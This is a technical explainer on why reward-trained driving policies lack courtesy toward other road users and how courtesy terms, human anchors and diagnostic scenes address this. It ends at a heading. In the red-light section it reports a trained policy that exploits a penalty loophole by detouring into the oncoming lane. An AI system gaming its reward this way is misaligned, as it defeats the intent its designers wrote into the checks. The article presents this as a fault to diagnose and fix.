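# Courteous behavior in robots trained on rewards: driving and moving through crowds

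## What human movement contains that a robot's reward leaves out

Courteous drivers and pedestrians limit how much they inconvenience other people, beyond avoiding collisions and obeying the law. Drivers leave a gap, take turns at a junction or wait a moment so that someone else doesn't have to brake, and pedestrians do much the same in a crowded corridor. Robot cars and delivery robots have to move among these people. Engineers can train a robot's planner, the software that picks its movements, by scoring it on whether the robot reaches its destination without a crash, but that score doesn't measure whether anyone else had to brake along the way.

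### One merge and its score

A robot car is in a lane that joins another, and neither lane has priority. A human driver is approaching in the other lane, slightly behind. The robot car can merge ahead, which forces the human to brake if the gap is small, or it can drop back and merge behind. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) models aggressive main-road drivers as following about one second behind the next car and conservative ones about two, based on recorded highway traffic. At 50 km/h, those gaps are roughly 14 and 28 metres, so a car that merges into the shorter one leaves a few metres between itself and the human's car.

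In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) simulated a car merging into a human driver's lane. The car they call selfish, whose objective covered only its own safety, speed and comfort, merged into a small gap and the human braked. They then penalized the car for how much worse off it made the human. As they increased the penalty step by step, the gap widened until the human could hold a steady speed. When the human drove slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind.

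A few terms help explain why the selfish merge wins by default. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action. In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program runs the policy many times, adds up the score, called the task reward, for each run, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used about the simplest task reward possible: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They kept it simple to isolate what human data adds.

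In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the tight merge reaches the goal in 6 seconds and crashes once in a hundred tries, while the considerate merge takes 7 seconds and crashes once in a thousand. Their average scores are 0.98 and 0.998. The considerate merge scores slightly higher only because it crashes less, since the score doesn't count the human's braking.

Discounting reverses even this small advantage. RL programs usually multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every time step before it arrives, so later rewards count for less. If the factor is 0.99, there are ten steps per second, and any crash comes at three seconds, the tight merge is worth about 0.53 and the considerate one about 0.49. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on the bare reward finished its trips in 38 steps on average, against 64 for a version that they also held close to human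 driving. They attribute the hurry to discounting, and point out that a human driver wants to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

### Four things that courtesy is not

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list collisions, obedience to the law, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car as separate attributes of a drive. Planners and their tests often treat these attributes as one, and each can differ from courtesy.

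Safety is the easiest goal to confuse with courtesy. A tight merge without contact counts as safe even if it makes a human driver brake. Caution doesn't make a good partner either, because someone who hangs back when it is plainly their turn leaves the other party unsure what they will do. For *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters from 96 people playing a game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle on crossing paths. They then put five language models into moments from those encounters. When told to put avoiding collisions above going first, the models kept collisions down but went first less often than people did in the same positions.

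Courtesy also differs from legality. The tight merge is rude but breaks no rule of priority, since neither lane has priority. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes the reverse case, in which most violations were illegal without being rude. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in a simulator. In 62 percent of them, there was nobody at the junction whom the car needed to deal with. In another 24 percent, the car stopped to let someone through, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it failed to stop and created danger.

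Comfort for the passenger can even work against comfort for others. The reward used by Sisask and colleagues penalizes the car whenever its own acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², but not when it makes another driver brake. The car is therefore penalized for braking sharply to let somebody in, but not for cutting in smoothly, however hard the driver behind has to brake.

Human-likeness is the subtlest of the four. Many drivers slow at a stop sign on an empty road and roll through, which is illegal but doesn't harm or inconvenience anyone, and many also cut into one-second gaps. A robot that copies humans faithfully picks up both habits. A designer may also want more courtesy than people show. Sun and colleagues suggest setting the weight on courtesy above the human level, particularly when the car has no passengers.

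### Why the norm is missing

Sometimes a reward leaves out part of human behavior because nobody wrote it down. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a reward for minimizing travel time. This would be a sensible instruction for a human driver, who knows without being told not to break the rules or endanger passers-by. An RL program does not add these constraints itself. Knox and colleagues, quoting earlier work, write that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

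Sun and colleagues observe that a selfish objective did little harm in older planners, which predicted where people would go and kept out of their way. The omission matters more in planners that also predict how people will react, because they can exploit the fact that a human will brake. A collision penalty covers part of the missing norm. Sisask and colleagues' policy, trained without any reward for dealing with pedestrians, gave way in 85 percent of trials to a pedestrian already walking over a crosswalk, mostly by passing behind. It stopped in 39 percent of trials for a pedestrian still waiting at the kerb. A likely reason is that the waiting pedestrian is in no danger of being hit.

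Adding the missing term to the reward is not always possible either. Sisask and colleagues report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line.

In other cases the reward includes the norm but gives it the wrong weight. Knox and colleagues test for this by comparing a parked car with a car that sets out and may crash halfway, and finding the crash risk at which the reward scores the two equally. With the +1 and −1 of the merge scene, 0 for staying parked and no discounting, that risk is one half, so a policy that crashed on 49 trips out of 100 would still outscore the parked car. Of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way (one of them for a racing game), seven scored a trip ending in a crash above never leaving. Under none of the nine would a car have to drive more safely than a legally drunk American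 of 16 or 17 to outscore the parked car.

If designers misjudge the weight of a crash this badly, they are unlikely to get the weight of a stranger's braking right at the first attempt. In the worked example, the tight merge scored higher by about 0.04 after discounting, so the robot would still choose it if the discounted penalty for the braking were less than that.

The third reason is that some norms are conventions, which work only if everyone follows the same one. Driving on the right, for example, is no better than driving on the left. This matters most in self-play, the kind of RL in which the other road users are copies of the policy in training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that these copies have no reason to prefer one side of the road. They may also drive closer together than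 human comfort and reaction times allow, since each shares the road with identical drivers.

Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one. The copies of the policy had an order of passing that worked among themselves but had little to do with the order marked by the stop lines. More training on the same reward does not favor the human order, because both orders earn the same score.

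People also follow an order when they merge. In the recordings behind *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), the further ahead a car was projected to be at the merge (its headway advantage), the more likely its driver was to go first. For a given headway advantage, the faster car was less likely to go first. A robot that has never encountered this habit will misread the driver next to it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured the effect with log replay, a test in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the robot. On unfamiliar scenes, their reward-only policy collided in 9 percent of cases when driving among copies of itself and in 27 percent against the recordings. Part of that increase is an artifact of the test, since a recorded driver cannot brake to avoid a collision, but a real driver who has to brake is still worse off because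 of the misunderstanding.

### Learning from people as well as from scores

Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that an expert can give a robot feedback by rewarding what it does or by showing it what to do. Recorded human trajectories used as training data are demonstrations, the second kind of feedback. The simplest way to use them is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation.

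A policy trained only to clone human driving drives poorly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a policy on 30 minutes of driving, and it matched the recorded actions 97 to 99 percent of the time. But when it controlled a car in unfamiliar scenes, it reached its goal in fewer than half of the log-replay tests. Small errors lead a cloned policy into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

An engineer can combine the two kinds of feedback by cloning a policy from human data, freezing it, and then training a second policy by RL with a penalty for departing from the frozen one. The frozen policy is called a human anchor. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is the sum over all actions of the anchor's probability for each action times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the second policy's.

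Suppose the anchor merges ahead 20 percent of the time and behind 80 percent. A policy with the same habits has a divergence of 0. A policy that splits evenly has a divergence of 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19, and one that merges ahead 90 percent of the time has a divergence of about 1.36. The penalty grows steeply as the policy gives up something that people usually do. The result also depends on which distribution comes first. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the policy first and the anchor second, which gives about 1.15 for the policy that merges ahead 90 percent of the time.

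Tests of such policies often measure at-fault collisions and realism. A collision is at-fault if the tested car caused it, which excludes cases such as a replayed car hitting it from behind. A realism score measures how closely simulated movement matches the statistics of recorded human movement, and a policy can score high on it while crashing more than its rivals.

### How a demonstration carries a norm, and how a learner drops it

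Anwar and colleagues use a cartoon to show what an expert's example can add to a reward. An agent is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly, and the shortest route crosses a bridge. The real bridge has a lion on it, which is missing from the simulator. The expert takes a longer route and earns less of the stated reward. This choice is informative because an expert who gives up reward must be respecting something that the reward leaves out.

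A driver who drops back and merges behind also gives up a second. Researchers call the task of inferring such unstated limits inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field. It is related to inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole objective behind someone's behavior. An early version, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), takes the demonstrator's task as given and selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely.

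Ten recorded drivers might all merge behind, for example. If both merges were open to them, and if people tend to choose whatever scores higher, each would merge behind at most half the time, and the chance of all ten doing so would be less than one in a thousand. A constraint that rules out the tight merge would explain the data far better, because it would make all ten certain to merge behind.

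The inference fails if the ten drivers were in no hurry, because then the stated reward was wrong and there was no constraint to find. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrated action obeys a constraint, maximizes a reward or does both, so it assumes the reward is known. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that demonstrations alone cannot fully reveal a norm. They therefore looked for it by comparing encounters that went well with ones that went badly.

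A norm present in the demonstrations can still get lost in training, because some methods copy demonstrators selectively to avoid learning their mistakes. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) introduced a filter based on the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The policy imitates the demonstrator only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the policy's own. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a current version of this idea: the robot imitates whichever scores higher, its own action or a recorded one, which is often a human correction. A robot arm trained this way learned to plug in a USB connector with 99 percent success in half an hour, while an established method took about five hours.

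For a USB plug, the rule works because the reward covers everything anyone wants from the task. It fails in the merge, where the critic values the tight merge at 0.53 and the human's choice at 0.49, so the filter discards the human's choice as an error. Wang and Wang warn that the switch depends on the quality of the critic, but their concern is noisy estimates. A more accurate critic doesn't help with courtesy, because the better it predicts the task reward, the more reliably the filter discards the choice of the driver who waited. A KL penalty towards a human anchor applies whether or not the human's choice earns more reward.

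## Checking what a reward-trained driver has lost

A policy that has learned only from a task reward can go a long time without a crash and still make people brake. To repair it, an engineer has to find out which habits are missing and what removed them. In the merge scene, the robot car may cut in because arriving early earns more reward, because it was trained only alongside copies of itself, or because it predicts that the human driver will brake. Each cause needs a different repair, even though the behavior looks the same from the next lane.

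### Discounting makes haste profitable

The merge example's reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, discounted by 0.99 at each step, with ten steps per second. Reaching the goal after 40 steps earns 0.99^40, or about 0.67, while reaching it after 60 steps earns about 0.55. If the slow trip never ends in a crash, and the fast one does with probability p at the moment the car would have arrived, the fast trip's expected reward is 0.67 × (1 − 2p). This stays above 0.55 until p reaches about 0.09. The reward therefore favors arriving two seconds sooner even if hurrying adds roughly 9 crashes per hundred trips.

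The break-even crash risk doesn't depend on the length of the trip. If hurrying saves k steps, the break-even risk is (1 − 0.99^k)/2, which is almost 5 percentage points for one second saved and half a point for a tenth of a second.

Few designers would choose these rates on purpose. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to training and leave it out when they score a trip, which is the usual practice for tasks with a definite end. But nearly all the driving papers they reviewed use discounting. Of the ten papers they examined most closely, only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so readers could not have worked out the break-even risk from the other nine.

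The time step matters as much as the discount factor. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used a factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds in GIGAFLOW, its simulator and training system for very large-scale self-play. With the simple reward above, saving two seconds would then be worth about a third of a percentage point of crash risk instead of 9 points. A long wait could still make running a red light the better-scoring choice, so the team capped red lights in training at ten seconds to counter the "impatient nature" of discounted rewards. They also switched off a small penalty for elapsed time whenever a car stood still, which made cars more willing to wait at lights and junctions.

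A hasty policy also drives farther in a fixed time. In tests on eight-second scenes in Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic, GIGAFLOW's policy drove 107 percent as far as the human drivers in the recordings. Two policies that Sisask and colleagues trained on the map of Tartu drove 120 and 137 percent as far. Part of GIGAFLOW's extra distance may come from the test, which set additional goals beyond the point where the human's recording ended.

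### Copies accept gaps that people do not

A collision penalty applies only on contact, so gaps of 2 metres and 20 metres score the same if the cars don't touch. The smallest safe gap depends on how quickly the other driver reacts. In the Tartu simulator, a copy of the policy reads the exact position and speed of nearby cars ten times a second. At 50 km/h, its car travels 1.4 metres between readings, while the car of a person who needs a second to react travels 14 metres. A policy trained among copies of itself can therefore learn to leave gaps that are too small for human drivers to handle.

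Such a policy can fail among drivers who respond differently. In Waymax, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's speed from the distance to the car ahead. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures there. In 13 percent, the policy left too little room beside a car it was passing. In 11 percent, it moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or from behind. In 14 percent, it hit a car that braked. They conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

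Copies may also settle on conventions that nobody else shares. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while a scripted car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither cleared the road. If two people were driving, one would usually back up or wave the other through. In the SPACER paper, Chang and colleagues counter such coordination failures by keeping self-play anchored to human driving.

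### Counting on people to brake

A self-play policy learns by trial that other cars brake when it cuts in, while some other planners calculate this in advance. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that first uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what human drivers want, such as keeping their speed and avoiding a crash. For each path r the robot car could take, it computes h*(r), the response that would suit the human best. It then picks the path that maximizes R(r, h*(r)), where R is the robot's objective.

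In the merge scene, an older planner predicts that the human's car will keep its speed and that merging ahead would cause a crash, so it merges behind. The newer planner calculates that the human's best response to a car suddenly in front is to brake. It therefore predicts no crash, and merging ahead becomes the faster of two safe options. If R counts only the robot's own time and safety, making the human brake does not lower it.

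Sadigh and colleagues' planner merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to get them to move into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. Nobody programmed these maneuvers, which came out of the optimization. A user study suggested that the planner could produce the intended changes in real people's driving.

A car that predicts people's reactions can still be polite, for example by backing up to let someone through. Whether it is depends on how the planner uses the prediction, and a courtesy term can penalize the robot for inconveniencing others. People also use each other's reactions. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this line of work, gives the example of a driver who starts nudging into a lane so that the cars there slow down.

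The prediction can also be wrong, for example when the other driver is looking at a phone. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, let the car test the other driver, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. The car learns about the driver's style and attention before it commits itself, but the driver has to deal with a car that is edging out.

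### Faults that show on paper

Some of this damage is visible in the reward before training starts. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, which they applied to 19 papers on RL for driving. One check compares a parked car with one that drives and may crash. The strictest reward they could test this way still scored driving above parking until the policy crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

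If a designer raises the crash penalty, a beginner policy that crashes constantly may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. A penalty for making others brake could cause the same problem, since the car can avoid it by staying parked.

Another check is to look for rewards that encourage a particular way of driving instead of measuring how the drive turned out. Knox and colleagues found such rewards in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for staying near the middle of the lane, for passing other cars and for not changing lanes. Each makes sense most of the time, but a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason to stay in its lane when it should move over to give a pedestrian more room. Rewarding passing is worse because it gives the car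 a direct reason to get in front of people.

Knox and colleagues also asked designers how they had chosen their rewards. All eight who answered had adjusted the terms or their weights by trial and error until the trained policy drove well enough. Trial and error catches obvious faults, but it fits the reward to the scenes the designers happened to watch. Designers who never watched the car approach a pedestrian waiting at a kerb, for example, would not have noticed whether it stopped.

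Knox and colleagues describe a simple comparison for diagnosing faults that appear after training. The designer takes a recorded drive that contains the bad behavior, changes it as little as possible to remove that behavior, and scores both versions with the reward function. If the bad version scores higher, the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward, and more training on the same reward will not fix it.

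### What the Tartu policies do at junctions and crosswalks

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, so they examined how theirs behaved around others as well as how often it crashed. The reward adds 0.25 for each waypoint on the route. It subtracts up to 1 for a collision or for hitting the edge of the road, and more at higher speed. It also subtracts up to 1 for crossing the line at a red light and up to 0.01 for each step of hard acceleration or braking. Smaller terms reward keeping to the middle of the lane, pointing the right way and moving faster than 2.5 m/s. The reward has no term for stop lines, crosswalks or other people's braking.

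They left out stop lines because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they didn't want a car to stop at an empty junction where it only has to yield.

Some rules emerged without help. In 128 scenes where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it moved to the correct lane in all but one. But it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns. A late change gets the car to its turn as well as an early one, but gives drivers in the other lane less warning.

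The stop-line scenes show how to test whether a policy follows a rule or only appears to. The main-road car gave way in 59 percent of encounters, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a coin toss would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Hiding the stop lines is a stronger test. It changed only one of 63 outcomes, and that change was for the better, since a car behind a stop line that had gone first now gave way. The policy evidently uses something other than the stop lines to decide who goes first, such as the cars' positions and speeds.

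The crosswalk tests used 64 scenes, each with a waiting and then a walking pedestrian. The car gave way to walking pedestrians 85 percent of the time, but that figure includes both stopping (14 percent) and driving over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian (71 percent). In the other 15 percent of cases, it drove across in front of them. Someone who expects cars to stop at a crosswalk would count only the 14 percent, and pedestrians may dislike having a car pass close behind them.

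The training setup may help explain why the car stopped for only 39 percent of waiting pedestrians. Pedestrians in the simulator followed fixed paths and didn't react to cars, so stopping never caused them to cross, and the policy could not learn that a waiting person might be waiting for the car. Its input also doesn't label which objects are people, so the policy has to infer this from size and speed. A pedestrian who stands still can look much like a post, so some of the stops may have been caution about an object near the road.

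The clearest loophole involved red lights. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84 percent occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently. Theirs penalizes a car that touches the stop line while the light is red, but CARLA also penalizes one that has crossed the line and hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16 percent, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to drive around the end of the stop line, and went through the red light without penalty.

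Comparing the total penalties for the two maneuvers, as Knox and colleagues recommend, shows why. At the settings used in the test, the penalty for crossing the line is 1. The penalty for driving the wrong way is about 0.025 per step, if the simulator measures direction relative to the lane the car is in. Two seconds in the oncoming lane then add up to about 0.5, half the penalty for crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues propose penalizing driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car comes from.

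They judged these scenes by eye, and for only one of their two networks. The method applies to other policies, but the percentages may differ.

### GIGAFLOW's better results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues started from a similar point but reached a much more favorable conclusion. They report that "robust and naturalistic driving" emerges from self-play without any human data. Their reward gives 1 for reaching each waypoint and the destination, and small amounts for good lane position and forward speed. It penalizes collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, driving against the lane's direction, reversing, and crossing the stop line at a red light. Like the Tartu reward, it has no term for inconveniencing others.

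Both projects varied the weights from one simulated driver to the next. In GIGAFLOW, the basic collision penalty ranges from 0 to 3, so some drivers are very careful and others are barely penalized for a crash. Each policy has access to its own weights but not its neighbors', so it has to allow for every kind of driver. GIGAFLOW also makes up to 5 percent of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 percent brake hard at random moments. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a driver that stays safe without cooperation from others, which directly addresses the problem of copies that rely on each other.

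The policy trained for the equivalent of 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. It beat the best earlier planners on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In Waymax, one of the three, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and by the researchers' own analysis only five of those collisions were both avoidable and its fault. In a separate test, where the policy drove among copies of itself with the reward weights set for caution, cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

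Some of the behavior that emerged looks like courtesy. Cars took turns where two lanes became one, resolved gridlock, and got through junctions that had no signals. Alternating at a bottleneck keeps everyone moving, so it can benefit a driver that cares only about its own progress, but waiting for a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't benefit that driver in the same way.

The evidence that GIGAFLOW's driving is "naturalistic" is weaker than the evidence that it is safe. It rests partly on a realism score of 0.62 in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic. Recorded human driving scores 0.72, and road users that never move score 0.50. GIGAFLOW did well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but poorly on speed and distance to the nearest object, the parts of the score that bear most on courtesy. It scored 0.26 on speed, lower than all ten other learned models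 in the comparison, and beat only one of them on distance.

The test does not measure yielding to pedestrians, because the script that controlled them stopped any pedestrian who was within half a second of being hit.

### Why the two results differ

Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce GIGAFLOW, so the two projects have much in common. They differ in the following ways.

| | Tartu policies | GIGAFLOW |
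|---|---|---|
| Reward per waypoint | 0.25 | 1 |
| Strictest crash penalty at 10 m/s | 2 | 4 |
| Penalty at stop signs | None | In the main text, but not in the formula |
| Faulty drivers in training | None described | Up to 5% miss other cars, up to 10% brake at random |
| Drivable lanes | 436 km | 136 km |
| Network size | About 0.6 million parameters | About 6 million parameters |
| Simulated driving | 57 years (Transformer), 630 years (simpler network) | 9,500 years |
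| Collision rate in Waymax | 2.20% (Transformer), 4.32% (simpler network) | 0.43% |

The weight on crashes doesn't explain the gap. Suppose the weights are the strictest, the route has the most waypoints, and a crash at 10 m/s ends the trip halfway. Ignoring the smaller terms, a completed trip scores 2 in Tartu and 4 in GIGAFLOW, while the crash scores −1 and −2. In both cases, staying parked would score better only if the policy crashed on more than two trips out of three. GIGAFLOW's policy crashes far less than that because it has learned safer ways to earn the reward. The check by Knox and colleagues measures how often a policy could crash before staying parked scored better, and a well-trained policy may crash much less often.

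The amount of road doesn't explain the gap either, since Tartu has more. Map variety can matter a great deal when there are very few maps. Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies trained by self-play without human data among Intelligent Driver Model cars. The policies caused collisions in 42.8 percent of tests after training on 10 maps, and in 3.2 percent after training on 10,000. But GIGAFLOW started from only eight maps, which it stretched and flipped into 128 variants.

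The amount of training is a more likely explanation. The Tartu Transformer's 57 years of driving correspond to about 6 billion of GIGAFLOW's steps. At 5 billion steps, GIGAFLOW's cars were only beginning to merge at a blocked highway, and those in the far lane usually failed. After 100 billion steps, all of them got through reliably. More training would therefore probably reduce the Tartu policies' crashes and clumsy merges. Other factors matter too, since the simpler Tartu network had eleven times as much experience as the Transformer and still collided about twice as often.

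Behavior at stop signs probably has a different explanation. GIGAFLOW broke almost no stop-sign rules in CARLA, while the Tartu policies broke them often. The main text of the GIGAFLOW paper lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed formula includes only red lights, and Sisask and colleagues are unsure which is right. If the penalty was used, GIGAFLOW's cars stopped because they were trained to.

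The difference in red-light violations remains unexplained. Sisask and colleagues believe their traffic-light reward is very similar to that of GIGAFLOW, which had hardly any violations. A detour also loses a similar amount of reward in both, about 0.55 for two seconds at 10 m/s. GIGAFLOW's mild discounting may have helped, because it lowers the gain from skipping a wait.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested another possible cause, the behavior of the pedestrians and cyclists that a car meets in training. Its cars, pedestrians and cyclists all learn through self-play, each with their own reward and way of moving. In a comparison version, only the cars learned, pedestrians followed scripts and there were no cyclists. On InterPlan, a set of difficult scenes with jaywalkers, construction sites and dense traffic, the full system scored 67.5 and the cars-only version 54.2. Cars evidently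 learn more from pedestrians who react to them than from scripted ones.

SHRED also matched human movement slightly better than GIGAFLOW, scoring 0.631 for realism compared with 0.619. On a later version of the same test, it scored 0.721, ahead of two self-play methods that use a human anchor (0.717 and 0.690) and behind a model trained by imitation (0.752). A method can therefore get a high realism score without human demonstrations.

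SHRED's designers wrote a good deal of human behavior into the rewards by hand. The collision penalty doubles when a car hits a pedestrian. Pedestrians lose reward for walking in the road outside a crosswalk and for moving faster than a walking pace. The comfort limits for cars come from an analysis of 80,000 recorded scenes. Chang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward leaves them out.

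Neither the GIGAFLOW paper nor the SHRED paper reports who goes first at a stop line, or how often a car stops for someone waiting to cross. Their policies may do better than Tartu's in these situations, but a low crash rate and a good realism score aren't enough to show whether they do.

### Scenes worth running

A few short scenes can separate the causes of a loss, particularly if the tester runs each one twice and changes a single detail.

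- An empty road, timed against a human driver on the same route. If the policy is faster with nobody around, the likely causes are discounting or a reward for speed.
- A merge one second ahead of another car, which brakes in the first run and holds its speed in the second. If the policy cuts in both times, it is counting on the other driver to brake. The braking in the first run measures the inconvenience.
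- A car ahead that brakes without warning. A collision suggests that the policy follows at a distance that suits only its copies.
- A main road and a side road with a stop line, first visible and then hidden. If the order of passing stays the same, the policy isn't using the line.
- A pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and then a post of the same size in the same place. Stopping equally often for both means that the policy is reacting to an obstacle and not to a person who wants to cross.
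- A pedestrian walking over a crosswalk. Separate counts for stopping, passing behind and passing in front keep one yielding rate from hiding the difference.
- A red light beside an empty oncoming lane. A detour around the stop line exposes a loophole in the penalty.
- A blocked lane with a car coming the other way. A lasting standoff shows that the two drivers share no convention for who gives way.

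## Adding a courtesy term to a car's objective

When a car cuts in because it predicts that the driver behind will brake, an engineer can keep the prediction and add a penalty for making that driver brake. Sun and colleagues do this with a courtesy term, a part of the objective that penalizes the car for leaving another person worse off. The GIGAFLOW and Tartu rewards have no such term.

### The price of making someone brake

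Sun and colleagues' planner works with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For each plan r that the car could follow over the next second, the planner predicts how the human would respond and computes

total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, H(r) − H_ref)

The car's own cost covers safety, speed, comfort and distance to its goal. H(r) is the human's cost, based on the same factors, if the human responds to plan r as well as possible. H_ref is the human's cost in a reference case, such as a road without the robot car. The difference between H(r) and H_ref is the inconvenience, and λ is the weight the designer gives it. The car carries out the first tenth of a second of the plan with the lowest total cost, then plans again.

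Some invented numbers for the merge scene illustrate how the weight works. The tight merge carries a penalty of 4 for the robot car and an inconvenience of 5 for the human. Merging ahead with a wide gap carries a penalty of 5 and an inconvenience of 1, and dropping back to merge behind carries a penalty of 8 and no inconvenience.

| Merge | Own cost | Inconvenience | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
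|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, tight gap | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 | 24 |
| Ahead, wide gap | 5 | 1 | 5.1 | 6 | 9 |
| Behind | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The car chooses the tight merge until 4 + 5λ exceeds 5 + λ, which happens when the weight λ rises above 0.25. It then chooses the wide gap until 5 + λ exceeds 8, when λ rises above 3. The car's choice is the same for every weight between 0.25 and 3, so a designer who tuned the weight on this scene alone couldn't tell 0.3 from 2.9, even though the two could lead to very different driving in another scene.

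### Inconvenience compared with what?

Sun and colleagues try three reference cases, in which the robot car is absent, does whatever suits the human best, or continues as before, for instance by holding its speed. In a lane change where the human only wants to keep a steady speed, all three give the same result because the human drives on undisturbed in each.

They differ when the human wants to turn right onto a road and the robot car is approaching on it from the left. If the robot were absent or fully helpful, the human would turn at once. If the robot continued as before, the human would have to slow down and wait. Suppose the human's cost is 6 for waiting and 1 for turning at once, and the robot's cost is 2 for going first and 4 for yielding. With a weight of 1, the totals are as follows.

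| Reference case | Human's cost in that case | Total if the robot goes first | Total if the robot yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Robot fully helpful | 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Robot continuing as before | 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The simulated car likewise yielded under the two generous references and went first when the reference was its own earlier behavior. Under that last reference, going first leaves the human no worse off than expected, so the courtesy term gives the car no reason to yield.

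Yielding earns no bonus because of the maximum in the formula. Without it, yielding would score 4 + (1 − 6) = −1 in the last row, and the robot would let the human go. Sun and colleagues leave out the bonus deliberately, citing prospect theory, a psychological model in which people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They conclude that a courteous car should mainly avoid making people worse off.

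The reference case affects the car's choice only because of the maximum. H_ref is the same whichever plan the robot picks, so subtracting it lowers every total equally and cannot change the choice. With a fully helpful robot as the reference, the human can never do better than H_ref, so the maximum never takes effect and the car minimizes its own cost plus λ times the human's whole cost. Sun and colleagues reject that simpler objective as possibly too conservative, but their fully helpful version leads to the same choices.

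Continuing as before also has a weakness as the reference, because the planner resets the reference to the robot's most recent action ten times a second. Once a car has begun to edge into a gap, the planner can therefore treat the edging as normal behavior and soon stop counting the human's reaction to it as inconvenience. Fixing the reference at the start of the encounter would prevent this.

### What the simulated cars did

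Sun and colleagues also simulated a left turn across the path of an oncoming human driver. The selfish car turned immediately, and the human braked. The courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the human had passed.

In another scene, an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane, so it has to use the oncoming lane to get around. The selfish car pulled out and made the oncoming human brake, while the courteous one waited. Sun and colleagues then added a third vehicle behind the robot car that could also pull out and get in the human's way. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the robot car backed up to block this vehicle, let the human pass and then went around the obstacle. Nobody had programmed this maneuver, but courtesy was measured against what a fully helpful robot would do, and holding back the third vehicle brought the human's outcome closer to that standard.

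Sun and colleagues admit that backing up like this may not be practical on a real road. The courtesy term also protects only the people whose costs appear in the formula, which left out the driver of the blocked vehicle.

### Finding out what bothers the other driver

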